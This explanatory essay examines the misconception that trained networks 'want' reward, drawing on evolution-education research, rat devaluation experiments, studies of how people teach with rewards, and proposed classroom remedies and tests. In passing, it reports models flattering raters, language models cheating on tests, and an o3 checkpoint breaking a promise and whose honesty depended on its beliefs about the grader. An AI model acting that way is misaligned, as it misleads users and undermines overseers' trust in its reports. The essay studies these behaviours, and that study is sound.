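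"The model flatters people so that they will approve" is harder to judge because, like the answer about the heart, it can mean two things. The speaker may mean that flattery is common now because people approved of it during training, which would be correct. Or the speaker may mean that the model has approval as a goal whenever it flatters someone, which might be true of some models but needs separate evidence.

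People build neural networks, so explaining a trait by design is sometimes right too. If developers wanted a polite model and rewarded politeness, the model is polite because they intended it to be. But they probably didn't intend it to flatter people. Training can give a model traits that nobody wanted, and those traits need an explanation more like the one for the beetles.

Even a sound selection explanation doesn't explain how a trait first appeared. Kampourakis reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's objection that things don't evolve because of their functions, since crucial steps in a trait's development come before it has the function. Similarly, approval can explain why flattery became common in a model's answers, but not why the model wrote its first flattering answer. That answer more likely came from pretraining on human writing, which contains plenty of flattery.

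### Replacing the update with a want

The comparison with giraffes works when someone explains a result by a want instead of the update. Imagining training with only the want or only the update can help show this.

Suppose a model wants approval, but the training algorithm makes no updates. The model flatters a rater, and the rater approves. The next episode starts with the same network, so however much the model wants approval, it is no more likely to flatter than before, unless someone puts the earlier result into its prompt.

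Even if the model wants nothing, the algorithm's updates still make flattery more common when flattering answers score above average. In the experiment where one version of OLMo2 learned from answers that another version had written, the learning did not depend on what the learner wanted.

Wanting reward more would not help a network learn faster either, just as a whale calf's need for air did not give whales gills. If a model wanted reward, it would have the most reason to change when it failed every attempt at a problem, but under GRPO a group of answers that all fail produces no change.

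### Where networks differ from giraffes

The comparison is weaker for a model that acts on beliefs about reward, as o3 seems to have done. For such a model, "It flattered the user because it expected approval" may correctly explain a particular answer. But it doesn't fully explain why the model flatters more often after training than before, because that also depends on how the answer scored and how the update changed the model.

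Updates also differ from mutations. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, and selection then keeps some and removes others. A training algorithm instead uses the scores to calculate whether to raise or lower each parameter.

In the earlier example with two actions, one update with a baseline raised the probability of the better action from 0.50 to 0.62, whichever action the policy took. A random mutation of the same size would be as likely to lower the probability to 0.38 as to raise it, and selection would then have to remove the harmful mutation. A network with billions of parameters has far more ways to change for the worse.

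The need-based explanation is a little less wrong for a network than for a giraffe. It is roughly true that the average update changes the network as it does because that change would raise the reward, whereas a giraffe's genes did not change because the change would help the giraffe. But the reward in the update formula is the score that the grader gave. Nothing in the formula represents what the network needs or wants, and a grader that rewarded answers the network "disliked" would reinforce them in the same way.

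Training still involves some blind variation. The random draw that picks an answer doesn't depend on the score the answer will get, and the algorithm can calculate a direction only from answers the network has produced.

The comparison with evolution is also flawed because evolution selects among the members of a population, while training alters one network. Kelemen says that students with need-based views typically imagine each animal changing during its own life and passing the change on to its offspring. Giraffes did not evolve this way, but a network does change during training, and every copy made afterwards has the change.

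A person could therefore correctly describe how a network changes by applying a mistaken idea of evolution. The nearest thing to a population in training is the group of answers the network produces, and GRPO favours those that score above the group's average. But GRPO uses all the answers to adjust the network, rather than keeping the good ones and discarding the rest.

The need-based mistake about reward is therefore best defined as treating a want as enough to explain what a network learned, leaving out the update that produced it. Knowing that evolution works by selection doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of training, nor is it necessary for understanding the update.

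### Rats that no longer want the food

Explaining reinforcement learning with dogs and biscuits assumes that a network wants reward, which is the point in dispute. The dog gets the biscuit and may well want another. People probably use this example because learning within one animal's life seems a better comparison, since it also changes an individual through experience.

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts because it wants a particular food. They train the animal to do something for the food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal still does it.

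Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also got another kind of food without pressing for it. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever but gave them no food.

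The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't easily explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing now produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. They seem to have remembered which food the lever used to bring and pressed according to how much they now wanted it.

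By contrast, a change of scoring after policy-gradient training has ended doesn't affect a language model unless the model receives information about the change, and even then its behaviour may stay the same. The rats' behaviour is evidence that food can be a goal for a rat, but not that a score is a goal for a network.

Animals don't always pass the test either. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that ate much less of a sugar pellet after the experimenters paired it with illness. In a test without food, these rats pressed the levers as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less than the other rats only when the levers began to deliver pellets again. Psychologists call this a habit, and it is closer to what the reinforcement account describes, because food had made lever pressing more likely and the pressing continued although the rats no longer cared much for the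 food.

The same animal can respond in both ways. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Straight after drinking the solution, half of the rats got an injection that made them ill. The others got the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

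The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats that had fallen ill immediately did the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action about as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also did the first action less often. The psychologists think that the two actions depend on different processes, and that a rat may have to taste the sugar again to learn that it no longer likes it. Other researchers have found that rats can sometimes respond to the change without tasting the sugar again.

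So even for a rat, "it does this because it wants the food" can be true of one action and doubtful of another a moment earlier. A single yes or no may be an equally crude answer to whether a language model wants reward.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a behaviour is a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that experimenters may mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit if they don't reduce the value of the outcome enough. A rat that dislikes the pellets only slightly may still find them worth pressing the lever for.

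The contrastive belief test of o3 resembles these experiments because it also looks for a change in behaviour without further reward. But it changed which behaviour the model expected to earn reward, whereas devaluation changes how much the animal wants the reward. A closer equivalent would be to convince a model that its score no longer mattered, then see whether it still did what it expected the grader to score highly.

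### What people see in a learning robot

Whether people believe that networks want reward is a separate question. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked people what they thought was happening while a program learned.

The study began with interviews with nine people, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning. The participants watched recordings of a Q-learning program that guided a small elf across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Their remarks included "It is trying to avoid the ice" and "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto". Of 264 statements, 23 were about the program's goals, 36 about its knowledge, 50 about how it made decisions and 18 about how it learned.

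The set-up encouraged people to talk this way, because the program looked like an elf and one of the questions was what was going on in its brain. Hilpert and colleagues recognized the problem and replaced the elf with robots in a larger online study. They recruited 35 people and excluded one for inattentive answers. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each participant watched six videos and, after each video, answered one question on each of the four themes, which gave 34 × 6 × 4 = 816 answers.

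The answers about goals included these kinds of statement:

| What the robot was trying to do | Number of statements |
| --- | --- |
| Achieve the task, such as cleaning up the dirt | 276 |
| Do it well, for example quickly or accurately | 55 |
| Learn about its surroundings | 13 |
| Nothing, because it had no goal | 4 |

People readily attributed goals to the robots, but less readily than the numbers suggest. Participants were asked in a questionnaire what goals the robot had, which implies that it had some. They had also just read a description of the robot's objectives and what earned it reward, so many may have repeated the description.

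None of these categories is about wanting reward. The participants knew how the rewards worked and could have said that the robot wanted a high score, but most of the goals they mentioned were about dirt, vases and medicine. If the incentive account came naturally to people, we might expect it to appear in their answers. The study therefore gives it little support as a description of what ordinary observers think, although the briefing about objectives may have steered those answers towards the task.

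Their answers about learning don't settle the matter either. These included 81 statements that the robot learned from feedback, compared with 59 about exploring and 27 about reasoning. But someone who says the robot learns from feedback could believe either that it likes positive feedback or that the feedback adjusts its settings.

Some of the apparently human descriptions were also partly accurate. In 90 statements, people described a robot as basing its decisions on expected outcomes. This was roughly right for the cleaning robot, which used Q-learning, a method that chooses actions by predicting the reward that will follow. A study of people's mistakes would have to compare each description with the design of the particular program, and Hilpert and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

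*Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of students and other learners, and found that these learners often attributed human characteristics to AI systems and had limited technical understanding of them. This makes the need-based mistake plausible, but someone can think of AI as human-like without having any view about reward. The review also searched the literature in December 2022, before most people had much experience with chatbots.

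### Reward as a message

People may instead see reward as a way for the teacher to show the learner what the teacher wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), illustrate the difference with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it is the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. On the reinforcement account, the candy might also make him more likely to use the toilet whatever he concludes.

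Their term "reinforcement" can be confusing because it means teaching aimed at a learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible, which is closer to what the incentive account describes. They contrast it with "communication", teaching aimed at a learner that interprets rewards as signs of what the teacher wants.

One experiment tested which kind of learner people have in mind by asking them to train virtual dogs. A dog had to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden, and after each step the participant could give it anything from a mild shock to a few treats. The experiment relies on the fact that rewarding every correct step can create a loop, which a dog trying to collect rewards would exploit.

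Suppose the teacher gives the dog 0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for stepping into the garden and 1 for entering the house. The direct route takes four steps and earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. But just before the house, the dog could step into the garden, return to an earlier part of the path and walk forward again. It would lose 0.5 for entering the garden, then earn 0.5 for leaving it and 0.5 for each of the two steps it repeats. The detour adds 1, for a total of 3.5, and the dog could repeat it if it had enough time. A dog that interpreted the rewards as messages would understand that the garden was wrong and go straight to the house.

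In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave rewards that contained at least one loop like this. The researchers also asked which combinations of treatment a dog would like, and 32 of the 39 thought, for example, that a dog would prefer two scoldings and three words of praise to nothing. So most participants created loops that they themselves thought a dog would enjoy.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that learned from the rewards. Some of the dogs ran programs that interpreted rewards as messages, and people taught them the whole task. Others ran programs that maximized reward, including a form of Q-learning. These dogs learned to stay on the path, but they generally kept collecting rewards there instead of entering the house. People did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps in response. Simulated teachers that mainly rewarded entering the house could teach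 every type of dog, so the task was possible. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

This is better evidence than what people say about learning programs, because it shows what they do when teaching one. But it doesn't prove that they thought of rewards as messages. They may have failed to notice the loops, which are easy to miss when judging one step at a time. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication theory predicts. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted.

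People also gave smaller rewards as a dog improved. In one experiment, after seven days of perfect behaviour, the total reward for the longest loop was no longer clearly above zero. People still rewarded correct steps, so the total for other loops may have stayed positive. People have good reason to expect a dog or a child to understand praise, so they might treat a neural network differently.

If people did bring this habit to training a language model, it could cause its own problems. Suppose a rater gives a half-finished program 0.5 to show that the model is on the right track, and three other attempts get 0. The average is 0.125, so the half-finished program is 0.375 above it, and the update makes programs like it more likely. The model may not learn that the rater wanted a finished program. Later, when the other three attempts are complete and score 1, a half-finished program with the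 same 0.5 is 0.375 below the average. The update then makes programs like it less likely, although the rater still means the 0.5 as encouragement.

Someone who doesn't think models crave reward can still make a different mistake, which is to read reward as a message to the model. A person who says "It learned to flatter because it understood that we like flattery" is crediting the model's understanding with a change that the training update made. Some language models may have this understanding, just as some may want reward, but neither is necessary for the learning.

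### Experts and their shorthand

It is hard to tell what experts believe from the language they use. The textbook phrase about maximizing a reward signal, for example, could describe either the algorithm or the policy. Ho and colleagues write that a dog that "simply wants to maximize rewards" would walk back and forth forever. But they also define their reward-maximizing learners with equations, so they clearly know what the programs calculate and use "wants" as a convenience for the reader.

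Kelemen notes that biology experts and textbooks also often describe natural selection in terms of purposes and intentions, and she thinks this adds to students' confusion. Such shorthand may mislead readers who don't know what it stands for, even when the writer does.

Ringer thinks most researchers are using shorthand, while Turner thinks the confusion goes deeper. Both rely largely on personal experience. Turner himself still made the mistake after a doctorate on the subject, so technical knowledge doesn't always prevent it.

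Kelemen describes a similar gap between what people accept and how they reason. She and her colleagues gave 81 undergraduates a multiple-choice test on natural selection. The students' average agreement that humans and other animals originated through natural selection was over 80%, but they chose wrong answers, such as need-based ones, 43% of the time. Those who believed more strongly that Nature is a kind of agent tended to make more mistakes (a correlation of 0.45).

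A researcher could likewise write the REINFORCE update correctly and still think about a model's behaviour in terms of what it wants. The results for undergraduates make this believable, but they can't show how common it is among people who train neural networks for a living.

No study appears to have directly measured how many people, expert or not, make the need-based mistake about reward. Asking them to explain a model's behavior would not be enough. Kelemen warns that students often answer open questions briefly because they assume the questioner will understand, and that they rarely mention wants or intentions even when such ideas may influence their reasoning. Conversely, an expert's "it wants reward" may sound like a mistake when it is only shorthand.

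A better measure would ask people to predict something on which the two accounts differ. For example, researchers could tell participants that developers trained a model with rewards for polite answers, stopped the training, and then, without telling the model, changed the grader to reward rude answers. Someone who thinks the model is always working for reward might expect it to become ruder, whereas on the reinforcement account it will stay as it is. Researchers would also have to ask for reasons, because a person might give the wrong answer only because they assumed the model was still being updated.

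## How the mistake might be corrected by teaching

Nobody has measured how common the need-based mistake about reward is, and nobody appears to have tested a way to correct it. But Turner and Ringer have suggested remedies, teachers have created school activities about reinforcement learning, and psychologists have tested lessons that address a similar mistake about evolution.

### Changing the word

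The simplest remedy is to replace the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", as Turner proposes. He complains about the "siren-like suggestiveness" of "reward" in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The sentence "The model behaves well in order to get cognition-updates" sounds odd, and a reader may stop to ask why a model would want them.

The new name has drawbacks. It is sometimes wrong, because when every answer in a GRPO group gets full marks, the reward produces no update. The word "cognition" also implies that reward acts on the thinking behind an action, which Turner no longer claims about policy-gradient methods in general. And a learner can adopt the new name without changing their mind, just as a biology student can write "adapted" and still mean "changed because it needed to".

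Turner's experience suggests that knowing about the mistake is not enough to prevent it. When language models began to cheat on tests, he almost accepted that his essay had been partly wrong, and he drafted a post saying so. Then he remembered that the essay was about models that pursue the reward signal itself, not about cheating. He blamed the word "reward" for the confusion.

At the end of *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer proposes a remedy that requires more work from the reader. When a model is described as "being rewarded" or acting to "get reward", the reader restates the argument in terms of selection, then tries to restate it without the word "reward", and finally considers whether it has become more or less convincing. This should work better than a new name because the reader has to supply the mechanism missing from the original sentence.

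To restate the claim that a model will try harder if developers multiply the reward for a correct program by ten, we have to say how the larger reward changes the update. Under GRPO, the update stays the same. If one program in a group of four passes and scores 10 instead of 1, the average rises to 2.5 and the standard deviation to about 4.33, so the advantage is 7.5 / 4.33, or 1.73, as before. Under REINFORCE with no baseline, the update would be ten times as large, but this has the same effect as a larger step size and has nothing to do with effort.

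The exercise can also remove something true. Suppose someone says that the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise because it expected the grader to reward finishing the task. The restatement in terms of selection, "training made breaking promises more likely", doesn't explain why the same checkpoint usually kept its promise after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Readers should be free to say that a model wants reward when they have separate evidence for it.

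### Doing the arithmetic

Students could also compute one update by hand, as in the earlier example with two actions. They would see that the formula uses the reward to change the parameters, not to choose the action. A teacher could then ask which number would be different if the network had wanted the reward more. For a given action and reward, every number would be the same unless the want had also changed the probabilities.

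This is probably the most direct way to teach what an update does. But it teaches nothing about what a large network calculates when it acts, and Turner's case shows that knowing the mathematics doesn't always prevent the mistake.

### Playing the part of the agent

School activities often use role play instead of formulas. *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) describes a computer game in which pupils play the part of an AI. Two pupils share a keyboard, and each steers a cup of hot chocolate across platforms towards a flag, collecting marshmallows on the way. Nobody tells them the rules, apart from which keys to use.

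At first the pupils try things more or less at random, and then they have to work out what changes their shared score. Each marshmallow adds 10 or 5 points, depending on its colour and on who collects it, and each move costs 1 point. Once they understand the score, they look at the paths from their last run and their best run, and agree on a plan to get the highest score they can. Later they try their strategies on new levels.

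The game correctly teaches that whoever writes the scoring rule in reinforcement learning decides what counts as good play, and that a strategy that works on one level may fail on another. But it probably strengthens the incentive account, because the pupils watch the score, want it to rise and plan how to raise it. For example, Vielsack and colleagues expect the strategy of collecting a marshmallow of the other player's colour only if it is less than five moves away. This strategy involves calculating reward, since 5 points minus four moves leaves a gain of 1. Pupils who reason like this resemble a program that plans for reward, or a network that receives its past rewards as input, more than they resemble a network trained with REINFORCE.

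Vielsack and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that the gradual learning of an AI "cannot be replicated in students", who also use logic. They want teachers to discuss the similarities and differences after each stage. Whether pupils learn the reinforcement account may therefore depend more on the discussion than on the game.

Vielsack and colleagues tried the game with pupils aged 11 and 12 at an Austrian school. They compared questionnaires from 38 pupils who had just finished an 80-minute workshop on it with those from 64 who had attended other computing workshops. The players' self-rated familiarity with the terms "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose more. The players also moved towards disagreeing that machines learn the same way as humans, while the other pupils moved towards agreeing. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers did not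 compare these shifts in opinion statistically because the two groups' opinions already differed before the workshops. They also did not test what the pupils knew, so a pupil who rated "reward function" as very familiar could still believe that agents crave reward.

A few changes would bring the game closer to policy-gradient training. The pupils could roll dice to choose each move from a table of probabilities, without ever seeing the score. After each run, the teacher would use the score to adjust the table and hand it back. The pupils would then be like Ringer's sleeper, who wakes to find that some actions come more readily.

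Another option is to let the pupils do the training. Vielsack and colleagues mention Hexapawn, a classroom activity from the 1960s that uses matchboxes much as Michie's noughts-and-crosses player did. Suppose a pupil draws a red bead from a box of two red and two blue, wins, and returns it with two more red beads. The chance of drawing red rises from 50% to 67%, and it is hard to believe that the box wanted the extra beads. However, a matchbox is a poor model of a system that can think about its grader.

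Some teaching tools let students change a reward function and see what the program learns. These avoid putting students in the agent's place, but they might encourage students to think that a system always learns what its designer intended. A level like the ones in CoinRun would be a good way to correct this, because the designer rewards reaching the coin but the agent learns to run to the right.

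*Learning from Experience* (Hoekstra, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning curriculum that Hoekstra developed at MIT for middle and high school students and tried in pilot workshops. The students didn't need a background in computer science. The project aimed to teach them effectively and to contribute to research on AI education. A curriculum could do both and still leave students thinking that agents want reward, so it would need a separate check for this belief.

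### Explaining why the mistake is tempting

The closest experimental evidence comes from lessons on natural selection. *Explaining “Why” Matters* (Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, 2026) reports on an online course for 127 elementary school teachers in the United States. All the teachers watched an animated storybook about an invented species whose noses become thinner over many generations. After the environment changes, animals with thinner noses can reach more food and have more young.

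The researchers then assigned each teacher at random to one of three lessons:

- **Control:** a video of about 3 minutes on natural selection, with a general warning that students often misunderstand it.
- **Description:** a video of about 10 minutes with the same information, followed by examples of need-based answers and the reasons they are wrong.
- **Mechanistic explanation:** the same material as in the description lesson, plus about 7 minutes on where such answers come from. The video explained that people favour explanations by purpose from early childhood, so these explanations can feel right even when they are wrong.

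The last two lessons both corrected the mistake. The difference was that one of them also explained why people make it.

One test asked about another invented animal, in a format much like the storybook's. The share of teachers who expressed a misconception fell from 59% before the course to 24% afterwards. The lessons were about equally effective. A second test, less like the storybook, had 15 multiple-choice questions about finches and lizards.

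| Lesson | Average score before, out of 15 | Average score after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 8.02 | 9.14 | 1.12 |
| Description | 7.33 | 9.52 | 2.19 |
| Mechanistic explanation | 7.86 | 10.71 | 2.85 |

After adjusting for the earlier scores, Elgamal and colleagues found that the mechanistic group beat the control group by 1.67 questions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). But it beat the description group by only 0.87 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The study supports correcting the mistake and explaining its origin together, but doesn't show that the explanation adds anything to the correction. Elgamal and colleagues overstate the result in their summary by claiming that only the mechanistic group improved on this test, since the average rose in all three groups.

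With about 42 teachers per group, the study was probably too small to answer the question. Judging from the reported p-value, it would have needed roughly 150 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.87 questions.

The mechanistic group also spent more time on the course, with about 32 minutes of video compared with 18 for the control group. Elgamal and colleagues reply that extra time should have improved the results on the first test too. This is only a partial answer, because the first test recorded only whether teachers showed an understanding, so it could miss a small improvement that a 15-point score would pick up. The teachers took both tests straight after the course, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

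A similar lesson about reward might explain that people learn the word from treats, pay and praise, so they expect someone to receive it. But the source of the mistake isn't known. It could be the word, the comparison with dogs, or the practice of calling both the algorithm and the policy "the agent". A lesson that explained the wrong source might not help. The results for elementary school teachers also may not apply to engineers who already know the update rule.

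Biology students can safely learn to reject every need-based explanation of a trait, but wanting a high score may partly explain a particular model's answer. Teaching people to distrust every mention of wanting could stop them from assuming that networks want reward during training, but it could also lead them to reject that explanation when it is correct.

### A test for students of reinforcement learning

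Teachers would need a way to find out which students make the mistake. Thorgeirsson (2025), of ETH Zurich, sent a message titled *Student misconceptions of reinforcement learning* to a mailing list, inviting people who teach the subject to help build a diagnostic test. Twelve experts had already volunteered. The group planned to use the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of surveys. They would name topics and misconceptions in the first round and anonymously rank one another's suggestions in the next two.

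Thorgeirsson announced on 20 February 2026 that the test was ready. It has 13 multiple-choice questions, takes 30 minutes, and can be given before or after a course. Its topics include policy gradients, value function approximation (for example, using a network to predict returns) and temporal-difference learning, which corrects one prediction using a later one, as Q-learning does. The group was still looking for courses in which to validate the test.

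As of October 2026, the group does not appear to have published any results. The programme of ICER (2026), a computing education conference held that August, includes three papers that Thorgeirsson co-wrote, but none is about this test.

Thorgeirsson's announcements list the topics but not the questions, so it is also unclear whether any question targets the need-based mistake. Such a question would fit most naturally among those on policy gradients.

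*Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft of a broader test of AI concepts for people outside the field. Each question has one correct answer. The wrong answers are based on misconceptions that the group found by reviewing earlier research, consulting experts and collecting data, so a wrong answer can show what the person believes.

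### An example of a question

The question below is only an illustration, and nobody has tried it on students. A proper version would take its wrong answers from what students say.

> A language model sometimes uses bulleted lists. Developers train it with a policy-gradient method, using scores from human raters. The developers have no preference about lists, but the raters tend to give higher scores to answers with lists. After training, the model uses lists much more often. Which explanation is enough to explain the change?
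>
> A. The model wanted higher scores, so it started using more lists.
>
> B. The developers wanted more lists, so training taught the model to use them.
>
> C. Answers with lists tended to score above average, so the updates made lists more likely.

| Choice | Type of explanation | What it may reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Need-based | The student thinks a want is enough to change the model, without any update |
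| B | Designer-based | The student assumes that training produces only what developers intend |
| C | Correct | The student can identify the mechanism, or at least recognizes the technical words |

A student might choose A as shorthand, so a good follow-up question is what would have happened if the developers had collected the scores but switched off the updates. A student who still expects more lists thinks that wanting is enough, while one who expects no change probably knows about the update and left it out.

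A student can choose C and still misunderstand the model. The question doesn't settle whether the model also wanted high scores, so a student who chose C because "models can't want anything" would get full marks without having that belief tested.

### A trial of the remedies

A trial could compare the remedies by assigning students at random to one of four lessons of equal length:

- a general introduction to reinforcement learning
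- Turner's new name and Ringer's restating exercise
- an update computed by hand
- a shorter exercise with the update, followed by an explanation of why the mistake is tempting

If the differences were about as large and as variable as in the evolution study, the trial would need around 150 students in each group, or 600 in all. The students would take tests before the lesson, immediately after it and three months later.

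The tests should measure vocabulary and predictions separately. To measure vocabulary, the researchers could ask students to explain a model's behaviour in their own words, then count how often the students write that it wanted reward. To measure predictions, the researchers could describe systems not covered in the lessons and ask what each would do. The descriptions would have to explain how each system works, so that students unfamiliar with a design wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

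| New case | Prediction if every model wants reward | Prediction if no model can pursue reward | Best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A network trains on answers that another network wrote, and on their scores | It learns little, because it earned nothing | It may change a lot | It may change a lot |
| A chess program searches for the moves with the highest predicted reward, and an engineer raises its predictions for capturing a queen | It tries harder to capture queens | It plays as before | It tries harder to capture queens |
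| A language model trained by policy gradient comes to believe that its grader now prefers short answers, but gets no further reinforcement learning | It writes shorter answers | It writes as before | Either is possible, depending on what it learned in training |

If the students who practised restating stopped writing "wanted reward" but made the same predictions as before, they would have changed only their wording. If the students who had computed an update improved on the first case but got worse on the second, the lesson would have overcorrected.

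### Learning the lesson too well

A person who has just learned that models don't "get" reward may wrongly conclude that no model can pursue it. Ringer came close to this mistake in the post that proposes the restating exercise. The title of Turner's essay also makes the mistake easy because it leaves out the essay's qualifications.

People can also overcorrect. In one online discussion, a critic complained that Turner's essay leaves readers with an exaggerated belief, then claimed that reward is the target for language models because they cheat to get it. But a model that aims only to pass its tests would also cheat, so cheating alone doesn't show that a model is aiming for reward.

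Developers who believed that no model can pursue reward would have no reason to check whether a model behaves well in a test only because it expects the test to reward good behaviour. They would have missed how much the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

Teachers could reduce this risk by including examples of systems that work for reward and systems that have stopped doing so. The recurrent network that learned when to switch levers, and the simple rule that could replace it, would make a good pair. The rule would choose much the same levers as the network, so students couldn't tell from the choices alone which system was working towards reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, replacing the network with the rule would save millions of arithmetic operations per choice. Evolution can make a similar replacement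 when it builds in a behaviour that every generation would otherwise have to learn.

For each example, a teacher could ask separately what made the behaviour common and what the system calculates when it acts. Training updates made the behaviour common in both the CoinRun agent and the late o3 checkpoint, but only the o3 checkpoint seems to have acted on a belief about its grader.
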